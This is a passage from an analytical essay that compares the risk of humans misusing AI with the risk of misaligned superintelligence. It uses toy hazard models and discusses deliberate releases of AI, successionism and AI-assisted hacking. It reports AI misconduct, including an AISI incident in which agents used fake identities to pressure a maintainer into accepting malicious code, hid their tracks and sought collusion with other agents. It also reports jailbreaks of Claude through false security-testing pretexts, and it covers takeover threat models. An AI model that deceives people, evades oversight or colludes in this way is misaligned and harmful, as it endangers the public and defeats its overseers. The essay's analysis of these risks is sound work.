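Believing in near-certain doom can also discourage people from trying to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in an economic model that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they give less weight to a future that may not come. The greater the threat, the less incentive they have to invest in avoiding it. Elga and colleagues' rule covers where to spend a budget, but it doesn't give people a reason to set one aside.

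### How short the period before superintelligence has to be

The five years in the first example did much of the work. If the hazards stay the same and only the arrival date of superintelligence changes, the shares become:

| Years until superintelligence | Misuse before it | Misalignment | Misuse after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 89.7% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 82.0% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 70.6% | 3.5% |
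| 20 | 45.1% | 52.3% | 2.6% |

Early misuse overtakes misalignment only if the wait for superintelligence lasts more than 22 years. If the wait is five years, early misuse would need a hazard above 13% a year to overtake it. So the ranking holds up well against longer timelines, provided that superintelligence is nearly certain to be lethal when it comes. However, the ranking depends on the 3% annual hazard for early misuse, which nobody has measured and which evidence about present AI systems can inform only roughly.

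In Lawfare, Kraus listed what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. A longer wait for that AI would leave more time for early misuse and so raise its risk. It would also lower the risk from superintelligence if people could spend the extra years using human-level AIs to work on alignment, as one critic of MIRI's essay hoped. Both changes would make misuse a higher priority.

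The period after superintelligence arrives could also be longer than the example assumes. If a misaligned superintelligence waited three years before acting, the hazard of misalignment would be close to zero in the meantime, and people could keep misusing it. With the example's other numbers unchanged, late misuse would rise from 4% to about 25%, and misalignment would fall from 82% to about 61%.

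A pessimist could answer that a superintelligence planning to take over would have good reason to stop people from using AI to destroy civilization, since a war or plague could wreck the power stations and factories it still needed. It might still help a user rig an election. This seems a good reply, though it makes humanity's protection from misuse depend on the self-interest of an AI that intends to kill everyone.

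### When one danger changes another

Both worked examples assume that the hazards are independent, so reducing one doesn't change the other. Koller and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unrealistic and can't be tested with data on competing risks. For example, how long people would live without lung cancer depends on how the cancer is eliminated. Better chemotherapy would prevent only lung cancer deaths, whereas persuading people to stop smoking would also prevent deaths from heart disease.

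The same goes for misuse of AI. Training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons reduces misuse but does little about misaligned superintelligence. Slowing the development of more capable AI could reduce both risks, so it hardly matters for that measure which risk is larger. MIRI's writers favour an "off switch" for frontier AI development, meaning the systems and legal powers needed to shut projects down.

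A misuse disaster could also delay superintelligence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, before superintelligence arrives, terrorists use AI to cause a plague that kills millions but does not destroy civilization. Suppose also that such a plague would frighten governments into precautions that lower the risk from superintelligence from 95% to 85%. The overall chance of surviving superintelligence is then 8%, compared with 5% if every such plague were prevented. On those assumptions, preventing misuse would make extinction more likely.

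It would be a terrible mistake to treat this as a reason to let a plague happen, and it rests on the shaky assumption that a plague would lead governments to halt AI. MIRI's writers themselves doubt that clear evidence of danger would produce the political will for an international halt, partly because shutting AI down will become more expensive as economies come to rely on it. Governments might also respond to an attack by building more powerful AI faster, for defence, which would raise the risk from superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful and gives people a 60% chance of shutting AI down after a frightening near-disaster. But he has in mind an AI caught doing something sinister, which points to misalignment much more directly than a plague caused by terrorists does.

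### Harm that doesn't end everything

In the medical model, death is final, but a patient who recovers from a stroke is still at risk from everything else. Most conceivable misuse of AI is like the stroke, since people could rebuild after a large cyberattack or even a plague that killed millions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a lasting loss of human control over the future, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene and why no survivors could adapt, given how widely people are spread across the world. The 3% hazard in the worked example should therefore cover only misuse that leads to one of these outcomes, which is a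 small part of what people usually mean by misuse.

Their list also makes pre-emption less one-sided than it would be if only extinction counted. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would count as a final state even if it killed few people, and it might be worse than extinction.

A reader of Barnett and Scher's paper complained in an online discussion that their chart of four risks mixed up these two levels of harm. Misuse could mean anything from a billion dollars of damage in a cyberattack to the death of everyone, and war could mean a conflict with fewer than a million deaths or a nuclear exchange from which civilization never recovers. The reader worried that policymakers might one day have to trade these risks off and would need to know which ones are irreversible.

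A defender of the paper agreed that it conflated the two levels, but pointed out that readers could rank the risks themselves. For people who care most about the distant future, the defender suggested ranking loss of control first, then permanent bad values, then misuse and war. The defender also doubted that the right decision-makers were close to facing such a choice.

The reader was right about the chart. Pessimists rank risks by whether they could end humanity's future, and giving misuse and loss of control the same rating hides that. Rating recoverable disasters separately doesn't make them unimportant, because a later catastrophe wouldn't undo the deaths they caused.

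*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a similar mistake, that of accepting a new risk because it is smaller than the risks people already face. Almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years whatever happens, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for saying that far more people die naturally.

Suppose a plague kills 10 million people two years before superintelligence arrives, and superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone. On average, half a million of the victims would otherwise have survived superintelligence and lived out their lives. The other 9.5 million lost at least two years each. If that chance is only 20%, an average of 8 million of the victims would have survived superintelligence.

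## What if people release a dangerous AI on purpose, or take its side?

The cap on the probability of misuse depends on the assumption that a superintelligence that obeys nobody is useless to a malicious person. That holds for someone who wants the AI to do a particular job, but not for someone who only wants to unleash it, meaning to deliberately release it to act without human control. If the pessimists are right about what a misaligned superintelligence would do, a person who unleashed one could cause human extinction without solving any part of the alignment problem.

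### A feeble first attempt

In 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got around the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the agent was instructed to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people. According to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety research, it also tried to contact other AIs for help in harming humanity.

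It got no further, because it could not make long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread. AI has since overcome at least one of those limits, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

ChaosGPT was ordinary misuse in one respect, because it roughly followed its instructions. But those instructions included achieving global dominance and immortality, and an AI that had done so would no longer be under its maker's control. Anyone who gave them seriously would be asking to lose control, and would hardly mind if the AI then pursued a different goal that was just as deadly. Hendrycks and colleagues think that releasing a more sophisticated version could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm anyone.

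### How much a deliberate release would add

In the earlier example, a superintelligence had a 5% chance of obeying someone, and people misused a third of the obedient ones, so the chance of misuse was 1.7%. Suppose people also deliberately release one in five of the superintelligences that obey nobody. That adds 19 percentage points and brings the chance of misuse to almost 21%, about four times the supposed cap of 5%.

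The chance of catastrophe rises by less, because many of those AIs would have escaped anyway. The table keeps the same invented numbers and varies the chance that the developers would have contained the AI if nobody had released it on purpose. It assumes that a disobedient superintelligence kills everyone if it gets out and harms nobody if it doesn't.

| Chance that developers would contain a disobedient AI | Catastrophe without deliberate releases | Added by deliberate releases |
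|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.8% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 49.2% | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 11.2% | 17.1 points |

The strongest pessimists are in the first row. They don't expect anyone to contain a superintelligence for long, so people who might let one out make little difference to their forecast. Someone who trusts containment has much more reason to worry about those people. OpenAI, for example, has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a troublesome model, but that protects the public only as long as nobody steals or leaks it.

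The risk of a deliberate release depends heavily on how many people have access. If *n* people could each release an AI, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten thousand, this is about 10% a year for a thousand people and 63% for ten thousand. If a company publishes the model for anyone to download, it is close to certain. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about misuse in general: one person can cause a disaster even if almost everyone else is careful.

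### Who would want to do it

Some people would release a dangerous AI to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world. They add that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population, and that people who lose their livelihoods to AI may want revenge. The 3% figure is weak evidence, because very few people with either condition want to kill everyone, including themselves. Aum Shinrikyo is much better evidence, because it was an organised group with money that held this aim and acted on it.

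Other people might release an AI out of affection, without wishing anyone harm. Hendrycks and colleagues expect many people to form emotional bonds with AI companions, and some of those people to demand rights or autonomy for their companions.

A third motive is the belief that AI ought to succeed humanity. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has called AIs humanity's rightful heirs and described the wish to keep humans in control as "speciesist", according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, set out an argument for succession in a September 2025 interview with Patel. It has four steps:

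- No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable. The first step of his argument is the weakest, because countries can agree not to build one particular thing without agreeing on how to run the world. The argument also gives no reason to think succession would be good. Sutton grants that it could turn out well or badly, and he recommends a hopeful attitude partly because he thinks humanity's record is poor.

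He also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. By that standard it would be wrong to release an AI on a world that had not agreed to it. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues quote him as saying that "we should not resist succession", and in his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) he urged people to embrace AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development. It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable.

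The economist Robin Hanson defends a similar view in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AIs count as descendants, in the literal sense used in evolutionary theory, because they will inherit human culture. This might explain why people would tolerate AIs very different from themselves, but the pessimists are worried about AIs that kill humans.

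It is hard to say how many people hold such views. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes the position as niche, with influential believers. In May 2026, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reported on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool.

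In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. His meaning is uncertain, because he has also supported technology that would connect human brains to machines so that people can keep up with AI.

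Émile Torres, a critic of these movements, thinks the word "successionism" hides a larger group. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley want posthuman beings to replace our species, but hope to become those beings themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. For that they need an aligned AI, so the obedience argument applies to them as it does to a would-be dictator.

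People who want a *worthy* successor face a similar difficulty. Some of them think that nobody should align AIs with human values, because AIs may become our moral superiors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to be alien. The two sides disagree about whether great intelligence brings good values with it. If it doesn't, an AI unleashed to improve the universe would probably fill it with something worthless.

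Other people seem resigned to AI rule without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who told her that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He feared extinction more than AI rule. He is one unnamed person, although Teslo says she often met this attitude after moving to San Francisco.

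In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humans would, and should, safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the Axios report, which relied on unnamed sources and quoted rivals who had an interest in making Anthropic look bad. Amodei called the claim absurd and said, in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI.

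People might hand authority to an AI because they believe it is benevolent, rather than release a dangerous one on purpose. A pessimist would expect the same result, because nobody can currently check whether that belief is true.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies presenting humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told Jacobin in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that it should be a crime to deliberately build AIs that have their own self-interest and could overpower us.

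The most common motive is probably gain. A company that gives its AI agents more freedom can work faster than one that checks every step, and an army that lets AI choose its targets can fire first. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this competition pushes companies and countries to hand control to AI systems. These people want an AI that serves them, so strictly speaking they aren't releasing a dangerous one on purpose, but they may still end up doing so.

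### People who help an AI

A dangerous AI might also find human helpers once it was free. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs would not have to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. He thinks AIs with roughly human skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they were about as numerous as humans and wanted to disempower them.

AIs with human allies might not need such numbers or skills. An AI can't sign a lease, open a laboratory or carry a package, but it can pay someone who can. Some people might help because they believe in succession, and others because the AI offers them an advantage over their enemies. A misaligned AI could help a general win a war without being loyal to him, as long as it kept its side of the bargain while it still needed him. Together they would form what Ngo calls a "misaligned coalition".

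Many helpers might not know that they were helping an AI. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, saw agents try to recruit people in this way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

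In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind.

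AISI found no evidence that anyone suffered real harm, and it warns against reading too much into the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise by legitimate means. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

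The agents were trying to finish a task AISI had set them, so this is not evidence that they wanted power. It does show that an AI can try to get human help by deception without anyone telling it to. A careful maintainer stopped the attempt this time, but AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Help from people would probably make an AI takeover happen sooner, which strengthens the pre-emption argument because it leaves less time for other disasters. Their help also gives ordinary institutions a chance to intervene. Banks can question strange payments, police can arrest accomplices, and software maintainers can refuse suspicious code.

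Yudkowsky and Soares would not take much comfort from this. The second part of their book describes an AI ending a world much like ours, but they claim only the ending as a prediction because they think nobody can foresee the route. An AI that fails to find helpers might succeed some other way. They also object to AI company founders who worry that the wrong people might "have" a superintelligence. In their view, it would be under nobody's control but its own, and anyone who thought it was their ally would be mistaken.

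### Why pessimists think this changes little

Pessimists can accept everything above and still give misuse little weight. If releasing an AI is enough to kill everyone, the AI is already misaligned, and the person who releases it is only the final cause. A commenter on the AI researcher David Krueger's 2023 forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, made this argument about a would-be dictator, whose attempt would end like any other accident if he failed to solve alignment. Not building superintelligence would also prevent both accidental and deliberate releases.

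This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk of deliberate release is a reason to focus on malicious people instead of on the AI itself, but it is a weaker defence of ignoring those people. Before a halt, or without one, the number of people with access to a dangerous model affects how soon it gets out, so protecting models from theft would be worthwhile even on the pessimists' own assumptions.

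Solving alignment would not remove the danger either. Careful developers could then build a safe superintelligence, but someone else could still deliberately build an unsafe one or strip the safeguards from a copy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested that aligned AIs could stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports the suggestion with some sympathy, but notes that even Barak thinks we are not on course for this. The plan would require a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

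### Krueger's objection to the categories

Krueger objects to dividing the risks from AI into accidents and misuse at all. He thinks most of the risk is structural, meaning that it comes from the incentives people face, as climate change does. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks it is wrong to call the result an accident, which suggests that nobody could have known better, or misuse, which suggests that someone intended it. He notes that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom are full of companies racing each other and finding excuses to cut corners.

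Several readers objected that "accident" doesn't mean nobody is to blame. The official inquiry into the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant called it an accident and blamed many people. Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

One reader defended the distinction between accident and misuse on practical grounds. Newcomers tend to assume that anyone who talks about AI causing extinction means that villains will use it to kill everyone, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. He needs a way to tell them that he means an AI doing what nobody wanted. He agreed, however, that the two categories don't cover everything. He imagined two countries' AIs fighting a war as their generals ordered and everyone dying in the crossfire.

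His example and the unleashed AI show that whether anybody wanted the catastrophe is a separate question from whether the AI obeyed anybody.

| | The AI obeys someone | The AI obeys no one |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wanted the catastrophe | A terrorist has an AI design a plague | Somebody unleashes an AI to end humanity |
| Nobody wanted it | Two countries' AIs fight a war as ordered, and everyone dies | A company loses control of an AI it meant to sell |

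The words "accident" and "misuse" separate the rows, but the obedience argument is about the columns. Pessimists expect almost all the danger from superintelligence to lie in the right-hand column, whatever anybody wanted. Krueger's objection doesn't refute them, but it shows that "nobody wanted it" can describe anything from an honest mistake to a company that knew the danger and went ahead for the money.

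Krueger also doubts that the columns are as distinct as they look. The generals told their AIs to win but did not intend everyone to die, so it is unclear whether the AIs did what the generals wanted. He suggests thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. This makes it hard to judge an AI that mostly does as people ask, such as the agents of 2026, but it matters much less for a superintelligence whose goals have nothing to do with its instructions.

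Krueger's emphasis on incentives also affects what he thinks people should do. He expects it to be significantly easier for people to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until they can build it safely.

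## Can AI short of superintelligence be misused with catastrophic results?

Hackers already use today's AI systems, which follow orders well enough to help them commit crimes, so the obedience argument does not apply to this kind of misuse. The pre-emption argument holds only if superintelligence arrives before anyone does something irreparable with a weaker AI. Neither argument rules out a catastrophe caused with the kind of AI people already have, which is the most serious objection to the pessimists' view.

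### Harm on command

A forum writer made this charge before OpenAI released GPT-4, in *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*. (The high-order bit is the digit that counts most in a binary number.) The writer expects AI to improve in steps, with each new system starting in one research group and soon reaching everybody else. The writer therefore expects somebody to build a very capable system just short of AGI, called AGI-1, before anyone builds AGI, and some people to use it to do harm on purpose. OpenAI had stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people. When the public got Stable Diffusion, a similar system, those were among the first things they made.

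The Future Fund, a charitable fund, had suggested a 15% chance that, if someone built AGI by 2070, loss of control over it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future. The writer objects that this figure applies only if humanity first survives deliberate misuse of AGI-1, and after allowing for that puts the risk from misalignment "well below 5%".

The reasoning is sound, but 15% falls to 5% only if two thirds of the danger disappears along the way. The writer gives three ways this could happen. Misuse could destroy humanity first, work on preventing misuse could make alignment easier, or misuse could prove so hard to prevent that it slows or stops AI research. Only the first is a catastrophe, and the writer doesn't say how likely each one is, so we can't tell from the 5% how much to fear misuse.

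The writer also thinks that solving misuse would almost certainly solve misalignment, because an AI that refuses a cunning enemy's orders to do harm would hardly do harm by accident. A reader replied that this is backwards, because such an AI would first have to avoid causing harm whoever commanded it, which is the alignment problem, and someone would then also have to keep bad people from commanding it.

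Some existing safeguards target misuse without addressing alignment. Anthropic, for example, relies partly on classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of a cyberattack and can block a request without changing the goals of the AI that received it. But some safeguards are meant to address both problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed the extra safeguards on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to stop both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself.

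### Killing most people, but not everyone

A software developer who writes as YonatanK makes a bleaker case in *To the average human, controlled AI is just as lethal as 'misaligned' AI*. He argues that automation well short of AGI could give new weapons to groups nobody now considers dangerous, and that by replacing human labour it could also remove their reason to keep everyone else alive. They could then kill most of humanity and live comfortably on an emptier planet. Even if they used a disease, they wouldn't have to be suicidal, because their AI could also provide them with a vaccine.

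He compares this to the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. One fear was that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. If the bomb instead worked as its makers intended, they would drop it on a city, and for the people there the result would be much the same as if the atmosphere had ignited.

His scenario is also a reply to the pre-emption argument. Once the killers had no rivals left, they could stop developing AI because going further would be needlessly risky, and superintelligence would then never arrive.

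The weak point of the misuse scenario is the motive. YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, offered money for serious responses to the scenario. One reader replied that the leaders of great powers may be ruthless but rarely want to kill everybody, and that with an overwhelming advantage they would be more likely to strip other countries of advanced technology. The reader added that no country has ever had such an advantage, because a rival has always been close behind.

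That makes it hard to accept YonatanK's claim that alignment makes no difference to an average person's chance of survival. For the claim to hold, the people controlling an obedient AI would have to be about as certain to kill everyone else as the pessimists think a misaligned superintelligence would be. He still thinks anyone who fears being killed by other people is a natural ally for those who fear misaligned AI, because stopping AI development would protect them from both dangers.

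### What hackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a few of the break-ins succeeded. By the company's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

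Claude's training should have made it refuse. The hackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. So the AI was obedient enough to misuse even though its makers had tried to make it refuse such people.

Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic is describing the misuse of its own product here, and it argues in the same document that defenders need the abilities the hackers exploited.

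AI has since become much better at this kind of work. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten the following month, and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

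According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

These tests were easier than real attacks. The simulated networks were small and had nobody defending them, the AI started with access to the network, and the tests didn't penalize it for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems.

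OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it made GPT-6 Astra the first model to be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model two days later, describes stronger protections against harmful use. The rating therefore describes what the model could do for someone who got past those protections.

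Criminals and spies are meanwhile using whatever they can get:

- In November 2026 Google described the first attacker it had seen using AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human involvement. The attacker seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, as Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*.
- The same month the FBI warned that criminals were using a free AI hacking tool which lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).
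- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. The AI acted wholly or partly on its own in 79 of the 2026 attacks, up from 13 the year before. The tracker counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from people paying more attention. A malware catalogue lists 37 code names like GTG-1002 under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

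All this is good evidence that people can misuse AI well short of superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they can cause a catastrophe with such AI. The attackers still mostly rely on stolen passwords and systems that nobody has updated, and the new tools leave traces that make them easier to spot. But attacks are now faster and more numerous, and they take less skill.

### What AI can do for someone who wants a plague

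A contagious disease could kill far more people than a cyberattack, but the evidence about AI and biological weapons is thinner. In the best experiment so far, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks and gave some of them access to AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

If the two groups were of equal size, that is about four people against five, too few to show much about which group does better overall. The researchers' statistical model estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62, which would be a large improvement. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar one with the much stronger models of 2026.

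Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the lower of its two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. This is consistent with the trial, because Anthropic assessed what the model can do, while Hong and colleagues observed beginners in a laboratory, who may know the right procedure and still be unable to carry it out.

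Safeguards in biology have a weakness too. Developers can make openly available protein models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this works, but that someone who trains the model further may be able to undo it.

### Would the damage be permanent?

The pessimists' best reply probably comes from a reader of the essay on harm by command, who argued that humanity would still face a misaligned superintelligence unless misuse of a weaker AI destroyed humanity first. The reader didn't see how a weaker AI could do that much damage.

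The hacking cases fit this reply, since people can rebuild after a cyberattack. A story in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book is harder for the pessimists to reconcile with it. Kraus notes that the AI in the story, Sable, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic before it improves itself into a true superintelligence. If an AI at that stage could start a pandemic, a person could use an equally capable AI that obeyed them to do the same.

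A pessimist could say that nobody could make an AI like Sable obey, because it can already solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. This claim requires the obedience argument to hold for systems short of superintelligence, but so far AI has become more useful to criminals as it has improved.

In the story, Sable's plague lasts for years without ending humanity, and only a superintelligence eventually does so. The story therefore supports the claim that weaker AI could cause a catastrophe, but also the pessimists' claim that such a catastrophe wouldn't end humanity.

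Pessimists do care about such disasters. Barnett and Scher at MIRI rated misuse as a high risk, and although Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not concerned about any AI that exists today, their subject is extinction. Kraus's better complaint is that in the book's story, the world sometimes drifts into superintelligence without reacting to anything on the way. He expects visible trouble first, possibly including bioterrorism, and thinks public alarm could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". As Kraus says, assessing so sweeping a claim would take another book.

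### Is there time for it to happen?

Pessimists can also argue that people will have only a short time to misuse weaker AI. The reader who doubted that great powers want to kill everyone made this argument too. He expects an AI that can act on its own to move toward superintelligence, because it would gain from becoming superintelligent, and people would soon no longer be in charge.

The writer who worried about harm by command imagined someone telling every new AI model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity, and suggested that this would cause trouble earlier than innocent instructions would. A reader answered that it would do so only very slightly earlier, so preventing it would give almost no extra time for alignment. That seems right if a model needs nearly all the ability of a superintelligence to carry out the instruction. But creating a plague may take less ability,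 so the answer is not very reassuring about that risk.

The opposite view is that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power. Mechanize, the company behind an essay on unfalsifiable doom, compares AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. Mechanize expects AIs to spend time in this middle range, and considers that good news because people can find and fix problems. During that time, criminals and governments could also misuse AIs that are powerful but not yet able to take over. Carlini's *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* similarly places mass unemployment, an individual making a bioweapon with AI, and an AI that eliminates humanity on one spectrum.

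The earlier example, in which a shorter wait meant less early misuse, used the same hazard for every year. The real hazard probably grows as AI improves, so most of the danger would come just before superintelligence. Superintelligence arriving a year sooner would avoid much of that danger if the hazard in the earlier years stayed the same. But it would probably arrive sooner because AI was improving faster, which would also bring dangerous abilities sooner and give defenders less time to prepare.

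Companies can't keep those abilities to themselves for long. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was supposed to give defenders a head start. Less than a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking.

Models that anyone can download are also catching up. AISI found that recent ones hack about as well as the leading companies' models did four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this size, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Its users could remove any safeguards. Even if superintelligence were only two years away, anyone could have such a model for most of that time.

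The halt that pessimists want would make the period before superintelligence much longer. It might have to last for generations, and people would have whatever AI already existed throughout that time. Pessimists can therefore dismiss early misuse on the grounds that time is short only if they expect the halt to fail.

### Are other people already dealing with it?

Pessimists could also point out that plenty of people already work to prevent misuse. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep criminals off their products, and police forces and security firms have fought hackers for decades. The FBI warned about the free hacking tool within about three months of the first known attacks. Far fewer people work on aligning a superintelligence, so an extra person may do more good there.

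This is a fair reason for an individual researcher to choose alignment, but it doesn't show that misuse is unlikely, and it applies to some kinds of misuse better than others. For example, the people who protect banks from hackers are not trying to prevent a small group from deliberately killing most of humanity. One reader who answered YonatanK's offer agreed that this risk was neglected, perhaps more than other problems with AGI, though he thought such a group would probably rebuild civilization afterwards.

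The older essay argued the reverse, that investment in AI safety went overwhelmingly to alignment and not to preventing deliberate harm, but it was describing a small research community before GPT-4. Governments and companies have since put considerable effort into testing models for hacking and biological weapons risks, so the complaint is out of date for those two dangers.

### Can an AI too weak to save the world still ruin it?

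Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop other people from building a deadly one. Even if he is right, such an AI might still be able to do something terrible, because saving the world and ruining it are different tasks.

Someone trying to save the world with an AI must be able to trust it, because a mistake could cause the disaster they are trying to prevent. An attacker can tolerate an AI that often fails or makes things up, as GTG-1002 did, and try again. Attackers also need only one success, and small chances add up over many attempts, as they do with deliberate releases. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

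When a software company fixes a flaw, every customer still has to install the update, and hackers now use AI to turn new updates into attacks within hours. To stop a new disease, doctors might have to vaccinate billions of people, while the attacker only has to start the outbreak.

But an attacker who wants to kill everyone is at a disadvantage, because humanity can carry on if even one large enough group survives. Suppose people live in 100 separate places and a plague has a 99% chance of wiping out each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it kills everybody is only 37%. Real outcomes would not be independent, because a disease that kills in one city will probably kill in the next, but people on remote islands or at polar stations might never catch it.

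This gives pessimists a better reason than AI's weakness to think early misuse won't end humanity. It doesn't apply to people who would be content to kill most of the population, as in YonatanK's scenario, or to people who want to rule everyone else and so don't need to kill them.

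## Could a few people use AI to seize power before any AI could?

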